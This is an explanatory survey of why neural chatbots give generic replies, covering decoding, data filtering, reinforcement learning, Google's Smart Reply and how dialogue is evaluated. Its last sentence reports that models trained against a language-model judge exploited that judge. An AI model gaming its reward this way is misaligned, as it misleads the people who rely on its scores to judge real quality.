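The same network looped in 74% of passages with greedy search and almost never with sampling, which is strong evidence that the search caused the repetition. The experiment used web text, not conversation, so it supports the search explanation for chatbots only indirectly. The HUSE scores for top-k and nucleus sampling are also approximate, because the researchers had to mix in some sampling from the full vocabulary to calculate them.

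Li and colleagues' objection still has some merit, because sampling from all words produced incoherent text, which means the model's probabilities were not accurate either. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) likewise argues that sampling does not solve the underlying problem with maximum-likelihood training, and reports poor results from sampling on tasks where the input largely determines the output. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for cutting off improbable words. It proves that discarding words below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining word could really occur in that position, though not that it is a good choice.

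Sampling also makes a chatbot without a persona less consistent. If the network spreads its probability over hundreds of names, a sampled answer to "What is your name?" will usually change each time someone asks, whereas greedy search gives the same answer to the same input.

### Removing generic pairs from the data

Another explanation is that open-ended messages confuse the model. If a message appears with many different replies, the model may learn a kind of average of them. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, tested this by removing such messages from the training data. They measured how open-ended a message was by the entropy of its replies:

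H(message) = − sum over replies of p(reply | message) · log₂ p(reply | message)

A message that always gets the same reply has an entropy of 0, and one with eight equally common replies has an entropy of 3. "What did you do today?" scores higher than "What color is the sky?" because its replies vary more. The same formula also applies to replies. A reply such as "I don't know" has a high entropy because it follows many different messages.

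The researchers made three filtered versions of the 13,000 conversations in DailyDialog, removing pairs in which the message, the reply, or either one had an entropy above 1. They then trained a transformer on each version. Coherence in the table is the similarity between the word vectors of a reply and those of its message.

| Pairs removed | Share of data removed | Words per reply | BLEU | distinct-2 | Coherence |
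|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8.6 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.538 |
| Open-ended messages | 5.6% | 9.4 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.538 |
| Generic replies | 7.0% | 10.9 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.584 |
| Either | 12.2% | 9.8 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.572 |

Removing generic replies helped on most measures, but removing open-ended messages made little difference or did slight harm. This seems to count against the idea that the model learns an average, though the filter could detect an open-ended message only if the same wording appeared several times with different replies. About 60,000 of the 72,000 different messages had just one reply in the data, so their entropy was 0 however open-ended they were. Csaky and colleagues tried grouping similar messages to solve this, but the groups were noisy and the results were worse.

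On a set of 220,000 Twitter examples, distinct-2 fell slightly, from 0.0062 to 0.0046, after the generic replies were removed. The longer replies would have tended to lower the score, but both figures were far below the 0.54 for human replies picked at random. The experiment had no human judges, and most of the automatic scores kept rising long after the model had begun to memorise its training data. Cleaner data seems to help, but it did not solve the problem here or in Huawei's system, which was also trained on filtered comments.

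### Training on whole conversations

Maximum likelihood training scores each reply separately, so it doesn't penalize a reply that leaves the other person with nothing to say. In June 2016, Jiwei Li and five colleagues tried to change that with reinforcement learning, which they also used for mutual information. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, they had two simulated speakers talk to each other and rewarded each reply partly for what came after it.

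Each reply a earned three rewards. The first was for being easy to answer:

r₁ = − average over dull replies s of [ log p(s | a) / number of words in s ]

The researchers wrote a list of eight dull replies, including "I have no idea" and "I don't know what you are talking about". The reward is high if an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model assigns these a low probability as answers to the chatbot's reply. It therefore penalises a reply for inviting a dull answer rather than for being dull itself.

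The second reward was for adding something new:

r₂ = − log cos( h(previous), h(new) )

The two vectors are the encoder's states for the same speaker's last two turns, and cos measures how closely they point in the same direction. An exact repetition has a cosine of 1 and earns 0, while a cosine of 0.5 earns about 0.69.

The third reward, for coherence, was a mutual-information score much like bidi:

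r₃ = log p(a | last two turns) / length of a + log p(last turn | a) / length of last turn

The total reward was 0.25·r₁ + 0.25·r₂ + 0.5·r₃. The researchers trained the network first on about 80 million pairs from film subtitles, then with a mutual-information reward alone, and finally on simulated conversations, which grew from two turns to at most five.

To test the result, they started 1,000 conversations and counted the turns until a speaker gave a dull reply or largely repeated itself.

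| | Plain sequence-to-sequence | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| distinct-2 | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

The number of turns is a partly circular measure because it depends on dull replies and repetition, which are close to what the rewards penalised. The human judgements are better evidence. In each test, three judges compared the new model with the mutual-information model.

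| What the judges compared | New model preferred | Mutual information preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Ease of answering a single reply | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

The new model was much better over a whole conversation but hardly better at single replies. So training on one reply at a time helps explain why conversations stalled, but it explains less about why individual replies were dull. Some of the improvement came from ending replies with a question for the other speaker. When asked their age, the mutual-information model answered "I'm 16", and the new model answered "I'm 16, why are you asking?"

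The repetition penalty covered only a speaker's consecutive turns, so longer loops remained. In one simulated conversation, the two speakers kept asking each other's name and age. Both gave their name as Daniel and their age as twelve, because the same network answered for both and had no information about which one was speaking.

### Missing information about the speaker

Csáky argued for another explanation, that models lack information about the speaker and the situation. The two Daniels illustrate this. Li and colleagues had named persona, intent and grounding (a link to facts outside the conversation) as influences on how interesting replies are.

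If replies were generic because the model lacked information about the speaker, identifying the speaker should make one name much more probable than all the others, and even an ordinary search should then return it. *Teaching Machines to Converse* treats dullness and inconsistency as separate problems with separate remedies, but missing information could contribute to both. The persona-based models of 2016 gave the decoder a learned vector for each speaker, which tested part of this idea. The speaker's identity would help less with a question such as "What are you doing?", whose answer changes from hour to hour.

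Several of the explanations fit together. When the model lacks information, it spreads probability over many specific replies. Stock phrases are common in the training data, so they get larger shares than any specific reply, and the search picks the most probable reply. Scoring replies by mutual information made them more varied without changing the training data, so the data can't be the only cause.

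In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) suspected that replies were generic because the networks were over-confident, meaning that they gave too much probability to their top choices. This explanation fits less well with the others. In the replies Jiang and de Rijke plotted, the probability of the top word tended to rise as the reply went on. They suggested penalising over-confidence during training but did not test this.

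Sampling can help show whether replies are generic because the model's probabilities are too concentrated or only because of the search. Sampled replies should be less varied than human ones in the first case and about as varied in the second. In Holtzman and colleagues' experiment, text that GPT-2 sampled from all words was slightly more varied than human text, which favours the search explanation for that model. There is less evidence about the chatbots of 2015, since the Montreal researchers gave no counts for the sampled replies of their hierarchical model.

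### Sameness in current language models

Recent research on language models has turned to a different kind of sameness, in which replies are relevant and specific but closely resemble one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each model answer 100 open-ended requests, based on real users' messages, 50 times each. They measured the similarity between answers by comparing them as vectors, with 1 meaning that two vectors point in the same direction. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same answer, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

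The models in this experiment used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, so a search for the most probable answer can't be the cause.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same request are bound to share a topic and a format. They found that even when two answers to the same request gave different ideas, 20–32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't fully explain the similarity. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of the remaining effect is specific to AI.

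Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

The suspected cause has changed too. After learning from ordinary text, most current models go through preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. According to *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), this often concentrates probability on a narrow set of answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour answers the model already found likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A model that learned these preferences perfectly would therefore still favour conventional answers, and more data of the same kind would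 not help. The study's own experiments suggest that training on example answers, without preferences, need not have this effect, since it made some models less varied than their training examples and others more varied.

In the example of the 100 people, preference training could raise the model's own probability for "nothing much" from 10% to, say, 80%, so the model would usually give that reply even when sampling. Mutual information probably wouldn't help much with the metaphors either. "Time is a river" is closely tied to a request for a metaphor about time, so it would score well no matter how many models produced it.

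One remedy is to ask for several answers at once. Verbalized Sampling, a method from 2025, prompts a model for a list of answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. The probabilities may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking OpenAI's GPT-4o for all the answers to simple questions reached 92.8% coverage with up to 100 answers, compared with 77.6% for the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so models can still produce at least some of the alternatives after preference training.

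## Smart Reply: a sequence-to-sequence model in Google's email

In November 2015, Google put a sequence-to-sequence model into Inbox, an email app for Gmail users. The feature, Smart Reply, suggested up to three short answers to an email. The user could tap one, then edit or send it. Google had announced a similar feature as a joke on 1 April 2009, as The New Yorker's *Google's New Autoreply Sounds Great!!!!* (2015) recalled.

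*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) described the system the following June. The model resembled the one Vinyals and Le had trained on film subtitles, but replying to email is harder than replying on Twitter, where being on topic can be enough, because an email often contains a request that the reply has to address. The system also had to process hundreds of millions of messages a day. For privacy reasons, the engineers couldn't read these messages and could inspect only statistics and anonymised sentences that many different people had written.

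### Deciding whether to suggest anything

Most emails don't need a short reply. Some are promotions or automatic updates, and others raise sensitive or open-ended questions. If a newsletter contained the line "Where do you want to go today?", a reply model could suggest several sensible answers, but the reader would have no use for them.

Each email therefore went first to a small, fast network that estimated how likely the user was to reply from a mobile device. Its input included the words of the message and subject line, whether the sender was in the user's address book, and whether the user had answered that sender before. Given one email that received a reply and one that didn't, the network scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

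The system suggested replies for about 11% of messages. This also reduced the computing load, since the more resource-intensive LSTM didn't have to run on the rest. Kannan and colleagues found it could help to set the threshold a little low, because an unwanted suggestion bothers the user very little.

### What the LSTM produced when left alone

The reply model was an LSTM trained by maximum likelihood on emails and the replies people had sent. Before training, the researchers removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted text, and replaced personal names with a placeholder. The data contained 238 million messages, of which 153 million had no reply, leaving about 85 million pairs of emails and replies.

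The LSTM could write replies freely, and many were sensible. Its ten most probable replies to an email proposing a chat on Tuesday or Wednesday included "I can do Tuesday.", "I can do Tuesday!" and "How about Wednesday?" All ten accepted the invitation, so showing the top three would have given the user little choice.

Other probable replies were unsuitable for a product. People write "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone" in emails, so a model trained on those emails can produce such replies too. Removing swear words and misspellings from the vocabulary would not have been enough, because ordinary words can also form an offensive sentence.

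Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) describes the prototype's best-known fault, a tendency to answer seemingly anything with "I love you". "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, and the model defaulted to them when its confidence was low. This is the generic-reply problem, with a different stock phrase because the training data was different. Gmail's product manager told The New Yorker that the company's testers were very affectionate. The model also had no information about how the sender and receiver knew each other, so it could suggest the same reply to a boss as to a sibling.

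### Building a set of approved replies

To deal with the unsuitable replies, Google limited the system to a set of replies prepared in advance. The LSTM selected the best ones for each email instead of writing its own.

To build the set, the researchers started with a few million of the most frequent sentences in people's replies. A program used grammar to simplify each one, so that "Thanks for your kind update." and "Thanks for the status update." counted as the same message. The researchers then grouped the replies by intent, or purpose, such as thanking someone or turning down an invitation. "Ha ha", "lol" and "Oh that's funny!" went in the same group, although they share no words.

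Nobody had a list of all possible intents, so the researchers defined about 100 groups by hand and gave each three to five example replies. They then built a graph linking each reply to the words and short phrases it contained. Labels spread through these links. "Thanks!", for example, started with the label "thanks" and passed some of it to the word "thanks", which passed it on to other replies containing that word. In each round, a reply's mix of labels moved closer to those of its neighbours, while the hand-labelled examples were also pulled towards their original labels.

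After five rounds, the program picked 100 replies that still had no label, treated each as a possible new group, and ran the process again. It repeated this until the groups stopped changing, which produced up to five times as many groups as the researchers started with. Finally, people checked whether the highest-scoring replies in each group belonged there.

Frequency alone was a poor way to choose responses for such a set. 9to5Google, citing a Wall Street Journal story, reported that an early algorithm identified "Sent from my iPhone" as a popular response to emails. The engineers caught the mistake before any user received the suggestion.

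### Searching only the permitted replies

Kannan and colleagues arranged the approved replies in a tree, called a trie, because scoring every reply for every email would have taken too long. Replies with the same opening words share a branch. If the set contains only "I can do Tuesday", "I can't make it" and "Sure", the tree starts with two branches, "I" and "Sure". After "I" the only options are "can" and "can't", and after "I can" the only option is "do".

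The system ran an ordinary beam search but discarded any partial reply that did not follow a branch of the tree. The number of steps depended on the beam width and the length of the longest reply, both typically between 10 and 30, and not on the number of replies in the set. Google could therefore add replies without slowing the search much. The search found the highest-scoring reply in the set 93% of the time with a beam of 16 and 99% of the time with a beam of 128.

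### Choosing three different answers

The search returned replies that were good individually but still too general and too similar. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the top three were "Yes, I'll be there.", "Yes, I will be there." and "I'll be there."

Google described the first correction as a penalty for replies that are common in general, much like Microsoft's mutual-information score. Li and colleagues had found that such a penalty could reward ungrammatical sentences, but Google avoided most of that risk by choosing replies from a checked set. For the meeting, the penalty moved "Sure, I'll be there." from eighth place to first and pushed "Yes!" out of the top ten.

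According to Google's research post, this penalty made the system "less lovey". In *Computer, respond to this email*, a separate post from the Gmail team, Miklós (2015) credits feedback from employees instead. Both may have helped. The team apparently didn't ban the phrase "i love you", since Kannan and colleagues still give it as an example of the groups they defined by hand.

Next, the system went down the ranked list and skipped any reply whose intent it had already covered. The top two were then "Sure, I'll be there." and "Yes, I can.", which come from different groups even though they mean the same thing as answers to this question.

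The last rule corrected for the LSTM's strong bias towards positive replies, which may have arisen because people accept more often than they refuse, or because they refuse in less direct words. If the top two suggestions included a positive reply and none of the top three was negative, the system searched again among only the negative replies and put the best one in third place. In this example, that was "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." A similar rule added a positive reply when all the suggestions were negative.

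### How well it worked

The LSTM had a perplexity of 17.0 on real replies, compared with 31.4 for an n-gram model that used up to five words at a time. As with Google's subtitle model, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using the incoming message. A ranking test is better evidence. For emails whose real reply was in the approved set, the researchers checked how high each method ranked that reply.

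The last column gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the real reply's rank. A method that always ranked the real reply second would score 0.5.

| Ranking method | Real reply in top 10 | Real reply in top 20 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent replies first | 32.1% | 36.8% | 0.155 |
| Network with a bag of words | 34.5% | 42.5% | 0.197 |
| Smart Reply's LSTM | 48.3% | 57.9% | 0.267 |

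Ranking replies by frequency ignores the email, yet it put the real reply in the top ten a third of the time, which shows how repetitive short emails are. The LSTM did much better, so it was clearly using the message. Its lead over the bag-of-words network is harder to interpret because the LSTM both took word order into account and had more training data. It could learn from every email with a reply, while the bag-of-words network could train only on the small fraction whose replies were in the approved set.

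By March 2016, people were using Smart Reply for 10% of their replies in Inbox on mobile devices (Kourim, 2016, *Smart Reply comes to Inbox by Gmail on the web*). The system suggested 12,900 different replies a day from 376 groups. Users chose 4,115 of them, from 313 groups, which is a wider range than a short list of stock replies would have covered.

When the researchers turned off the diversity step and showed the three highest-scoring replies, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often. Kannan and colleagues called the step crucial, partly because 20% of the suggestions people used were in third place, where the more different reply usually appeared. The drop in clicks is more direct evidence of the step's value, and it suggests that the step was useful but that the product did not depend on it.

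### Replacing the LSTM in 2017

Once Smart Reply could only choose from a fixed set of replies, it no longer needed a network that could generate text. The LSTM read each email word by word, then scored possible replies the same way. *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017) described this as computationally demanding even for Google. The LSTM's replacement compared whole messages with whole replies.

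Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, built two ordinary, non-recurrent networks. One turns an email into a vector and the other turns a reply into a vector. Each starts by adding up learned vectors for the words and short phrases in the text, so it keeps some word order, unlike a plain bag of words. The score for a pair is the dot product of the two vectors:

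S(email, reply) = e₁·r₁ + e₂·r₂ + … + eₙ·rₙ

The e's are the numbers in the email's vector and the r's are those in the reply's. Google could compute the vectors for all the approved replies in advance. For each new email, the system then had to compute only the email's vector and find the replies whose vectors had the highest dot products with it.

In training, the network received a batch of emails and their replies, for example 50 of each, and had to match each email to its own reply. Common replies turned up most often as wrong answers for other emails, so the network learned to score them lower. The early versions favoured long, overly specific replies, which was the opposite of the LSTM's fault. One suggested "It's printed." and "I have printed it." in response to "Did you manage to print the document?"

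Henderson and colleagues corrected this by adding a bonus for common replies:

final score = S(email, reply) + α log p(reply)

The connection with mutual information is close. A network that learned the matching task perfectly would give each reply a score of log p(reply | email) − log p(reply), plus an amount that is the same for every reply to that email. Adding the bonus gives

log p(reply | email) − (1 − α) log p(reply)

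This is Microsoft's antiLM score with 1 − α in place of λ. At first, Google's first system penalized common replies too little, and its second penalized them too much.

With the bonus, the system suggested "Yes, I did." and "No, I didn't." about the document. The table shows how often users clicked on a suggestion and how long the system took, relative to the LSTM.

| Version | Clicks | Time |
|---|---|---|
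| Fast matching, then a slower network to re-rank | 67% | 10% |
| With a bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
| With better training data and use of other parts of the email | 104% | 10% |
| Improved matching network alone | 104% | 2% |
| With a faster search | 104% | 1% |

The bonus alone accounted for the increase from 67% to 88%, so users clicked more when the suggestions were more generic. Microsoft's judges had preferred more specific replies, but they were following instructions to do so. The tasks also differ, since "Yes, I did." is a dull reply from a chatbot but may be what a busy person who has printed the document wants to send.

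Google brought the new version of Smart Reply to Gmail in May 2017, when the feature accounted for about 12% of replies in Inbox on mobile. Some later work, including *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, wrongly gives this figure as Smart Reply's share of all Gmail messages.

Microsoft made similar choices for Skype, its messaging service. In *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019) chose replies from a set of about 30,000 and explained that companies keep such sets to prevent inappropriate responses. Even after rules had removed obvious duplicates, judges found at least two replies with the same meaning in 32% of Skype's groups of three suggestions. Adding a random vector, much as VHRED does, cut this to 20% and raised clicks by 5%, with only a slight increase in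 wrong replies.

### The user as the missing persona

Smart Reply could offer "Sure, I'll be there." next to "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Contradictory suggestions are useful in email because the user knows which one is true, so the model needed no facts about the user. A chatbot that gave both answers would be inconsistent, like the subtitle model that gave its job as both lawyer and doctor.

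But users could choose only from what the system offered. In the story that 9to5Google retold, the actor Shane O'Regan complained that his suggestions often included "Sweet!" and "Awesome!", which he wouldn't send to his agent. "I'm not a surfer dude," he said. The positive tilt that Kannan and colleagues had noticed also appeared in an experiment cited in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). The suggested replies were significantly more positive than people's own messages, although seeing them did not make people write more positively.

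Google soon began to fit the suggestions to the user. *Chat Smarter with Allo* (Khaitan, 2016) described a version for a messaging app that learned a list of numbers for each person, which Google called a user embedding, and used it to predict the next word of a reply. Someone who usually answered "How are you?" with "Fine." would get that suggestion instead of "I am good." The user embedding is a speaker embedding that only had to capture how a person writes, not who they are.

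Gmail now also suggests freely generated replies. In 2024 Google added longer replies written by its large language model, Gemini, for emails that need more than "Sounds good to me!" (Google, *Gemini in Gmail will now provide contextual Smart Replies*, 2024). Google (2025) then announced replies that draw on a user's past emails and files for details, and copy the user's usual greeting, tone and favourite words. For example, if a friend asks for advice about a road trip the user has already taken, Gemini can look up the user's itinerary. The user can still edit the reply before sending it.

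## The 2016 test of automatic scores against human judgement

Many of the improvements chatbot researchers reported in 2015 and 2016, including those of Microsoft's persona-based model, were gains in BLEU. But BLEU compares each reply with only one or a few recorded replies, and many other replies could be just as good.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which one person asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The recorded reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A model's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", is just as sensible but gets a BLEU score of 0.

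BLEU scores also do not depend on the message being answered. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that a suggestion to do something active makes no sense as a reply to someone asking about good movies. The suggestion's BLEU score against the same recorded reply would be the same whatever the question.

### The scores and the judges

In March 2016, Liu and colleagues, a Montreal group that included Serban, tested how well such scores agree with people. Six of the scores count shared words. Four of these are versions of BLEU, ranging from BLEU-1, which counts only single words, to BLEU-4, the usual version. ROUGE, from summarisation research, finds the longest series of words that both replies contain in the same order, allowing gaps. METEOR, from translation research, also counts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word as matches.

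The other three scores compare word vectors, so "film" can partly match "movie". Embedding average averages the word vectors in each reply and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction. Greedy matching pairs each word with the most similar word in the other reply and averages the similarities. Vector extrema builds one vector per reply by taking the value farthest from zero at each position across the reply's word vectors. Common words tend to have values near zero, so this method gives more weight to informative words.

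The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu corpus, with five replies to each: a random line from elsewhere in the data, one chosen by word matching, one from a neural retrieval model, one from HRED, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from the group's computer science department rated how reasonable the replies were on a scale of 1 to 5.

The researchers excluded two volunteers who agreed too little with the others. Among the remaining 23, the median kappa was about 0.55, higher than in most of Huawei's test.

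The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the replies in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last row compares the ratings of two randomly chosen halves of the judges.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
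| Greedy matching | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embedding average | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Vector extrema | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Other half of the judges | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The judges rated replies consistently, but the automatic scores correlated only weakly with their ratings on Twitter and showed no statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. Liu and colleagues suggest that correct Ubuntu replies contain technical words the models seldom produce. With only 100 replies in each set, the estimates are rough. The true correlation for BLEU-2 on Twitter could be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.52, and the test can't rule out a weak correlation on Ubuntu.

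Even the Twitter figures are probably too favourable to the automatic scores. Only four replies had a BLEU-4 score above one billionth. The other BLEU-4 scores differed only because of smoothing, which adds a tiny amount to avoid scores of exactly zero, so BLEU-4 was in effect a noisy copy of BLEU-2. Removing punctuation and very common words cut BLEU-2's correlation with the human ratings from 0.36 to 0.20. BLEU-1 also averaged 0.17 for replies close in length to the recorded reply and 0.10 for the others, although the judges rated the two groups about equally.

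In 2017, Lowe and colleagues repeated the test on 4,104 Twitter replies and found correlations of 0.04 for BLEU-2 and 0.05 for BLEU-4. Each reply had only one rating, which adds noise and lowers any correlation. But noise can't fully explain the low correlations, because a network they trained on some of these ratings reached 0.43 on the rest.

### What half a BLEU point is worth

Adding a neural network to Microsoft's Twitter translation system raised its BLEU score from 3.98 to 4.44. What such a gain might mean depends on how closely BLEU scores correlate with human ratings. If both follow a bell-shaped distribution and their correlation is 0.36, people will prefer the reply with the higher BLEU score in about 62% of randomly chosen pairs. With a correlation of 0.04, they will prefer it in only about 51%.

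The half-point gain in BLEU is an average over about 2,000 replies, so it may well reappear on new conversations. Even then, it wouldn't show that the replies are better. They could just be closer in length to the recorded ones, or share more words like "the" with them.

Liu and colleagues show that a precise result can be misleading. On Ubuntu, HRED had an embedding average of 0.580 and a plain LSTM had 0.130, each with a margin of error of 0.003. But on the Ubuntu replies that people rated, this score had a correlation of −0.14 with their ratings.

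### Microsoft's case for averaging

BLEU was designed for whole test sets. Gao and colleagues objected that Liu's group had measured correlation reply by reply, which gives poor results even in translation. They cited a 2004 translation study suggesting that BLEU is unreliable on fewer than 600 sentences.

Averaging helps because random errors cancel out. Suppose good replies score slightly higher than bad ones on average, but the chance wording of the recorded reply changes each score by much more. A single reply's score then depends mostly on chance, but over 2,000 replies the chance effects mostly cancel out and the small difference remains. An error that always favours the same system, such as an advantage from reply length, does not cancel out.

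Microsoft's researchers had already tried to improve the score. In 2015, Galley and colleagues proposed ΔBLEU, which uses several reference replies and weights each one by human ratings, from −1 for a bad reply to +1 for a good one. Each matching word or phrase gets the weight of the highest-rated reference containing it, and the total is divided by the highest total possible for that reply.

One of their examples is a set of references for the message "aww, i can imagine their disappointment". The best has a weight of 0.8 and contains the word "very". The word "cool" occurs only in "the weather in russia is very cool", which has a weight of −0.7. For the reply "very cool", the score on single words is therefore

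(0.8 − 0.7) / (0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06

Ordinary BLEU would give both words full credit, for a score of 1.

To test ΔBLEU, the group compared seven systems in 12 pairings on the 2,114 Twitter test conversations. They checked whether differences in score between two systems matched differences in human ratings, averaging both over groups of 100 replies. The correlation was 0.48 for ΔBLEU and at most 0.34 for ordinary BLEU. For single replies, the correlation was only about 0.1.

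This supports the argument for averaging, but a correlation of 0.48 is still moderate. Five of the seven systems were variants of one translation system, and another was a random baseline. Part of the correlation may come from separating real attempts from random replies, which is easier than ranking two similar systems. ΔBLEU also requires people to rate the references, and Liu and colleagues thought this was often impractical.

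A correlation per reply shows whether a score can pick the better of two replies, find a system's bad answers or serve as a reward for individual replies in training. The evidence is strongly against using BLEU for any of these. Comparing systems depends on the correlation per system, for which there is much less evidence. Lowe's group calculated it in 2017 and got 0.31 for BLEU-2 and −0.54 for BLEU-4, but from only four sources of replies, one of them human. With four points, a correlation must reach about 0.95 to be statistically significant, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

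Experiments from the period gave mixed evidence on whether BLEU matches human judgement. Using Microsoft's mutual-information score to choose replies raised BLEU, and judges preferred those replies. The 2016 reinforcement-learning model had a lower BLEU score than the mutual-information model, but judges clearly preferred its conversations.

A later competition showed that word overlap can fail even over a whole test set. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (2019) reports that a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6 on F1, a measure of shared words, while the best entrant scored 19.5. This trick is less effective against BLEU, which also counts shared word pairs and longer runs of words.

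### Two alternatives from Montreal

Lowe and colleagues trained ADEM, the network that reached 0.43 in 2017, to predict human ratings from the conversation, the recorded reply and the new reply. The correlation fell to an average of about 0.15 when they tested ADEM on a source of replies left out of its training data. They also warned that people often rate generic replies highly because such replies fit many conversations, so a network trained on those ratings would do the same. Sai and Das Gupta (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, found that even reversing the order of the words could distort its scores.

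Lowe, Serban and colleagues (2016), in *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification*, avoided scoring generated text by asking people and a neural network to pick the true next line from five. Paid online workers were right 74% of the time on Twitter and 66% on film dialogue, while the network scored 67% and 51%. On Ubuntu, the network's 66% beat the workers' 53%, but eight people with technical training reached 84%. The test is easy to mark, but it doesn't measure how well a model writes replies.

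### Why perplexity and diversity counts don't settle it

A model gets a better perplexity score when it gives high probability to what people usually say. In the earlier example, 100 people answer "What are you doing?" and ten of them write "nothing much". Suppose the other 90 each pick a different answer from 9,000 equally likely specific ones. Model A learns these proportions exactly, giving "nothing much" a probability of 0.1 and each specific answer 0.0001. Model B avoids the dull answer, giving it only 0.0001 and each specific answer about 0.00011.

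If each reply counts as a single word, A's perplexity is about 5,000 and B's is about 9,100. A's much better score correctly reflects that it is the more accurate model of what people say, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the chosen reply is any good. A search for A's most probable reply always returns "nothing much", while a search for B's returns something specific.

For the same reason, perplexity can't show whether one search method is better than another. The network that Kulikov and Miller tested had a perplexity of 24.84 with either method, but people rated its conversations higher with beam search than with greedy search.

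Distinct-1 and distinct-2 are calculated from the generated text, but they don't measure whether it makes sense. If a system replies "I don't know" three times, its nine words contain two different pairs, so distinct-2 is 2/9, or 0.22. If the words in two of the replies are shuffled into "know don't I" and "I know don't", there are five different pairs, so distinct-2 rises to 0.56 while distinct-1 stays the same.

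Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested this weakness in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, using sets of sentences about everyday situations. Measures based on word overlap gave high diversity scores even to nonsensical and randomly shuffled sentences. They were reliable when the sentences made sense, so a distinct score is more useful alongside a separate check of quality. Measures that used vectors to compare the meanings of whole sentences were reliable whether or not the sentences made sense.

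### How people and models judge dialogue now

The best-known current test uses people's votes and needs no recorded replies. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a message, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses the site and that its paid evaluation service earns revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

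Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million of these votes, all on pairs of models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters also became harsher. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend. Voters' choices between two replies were therefore steadier than their judgements of whether either was good enough.

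Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a language model as the judge, either to grade each reply or to pick the better of two. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared such judges with individual human votes in 4,676 Arena matches. In matches with a winner, a single judge that graded replies from 1 to 5 agreed with the voter 67.0% of the time. Averaging over variations in how the judging was done raised this to 72.5%. Chance would give 50%, and no judge could reach 100% because people also disagree with one another.

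Agreement also depends on what the judge rates. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated 50 samples of everyday conversation. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at above 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information, but at only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, about the same as BLEU-2's correlation on Twitter in 2016. Gao and colleagues warned in 2018 that a system trained to maximize a learned score could exploit it, and *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* gives examples of models doing so with a language-model judge.

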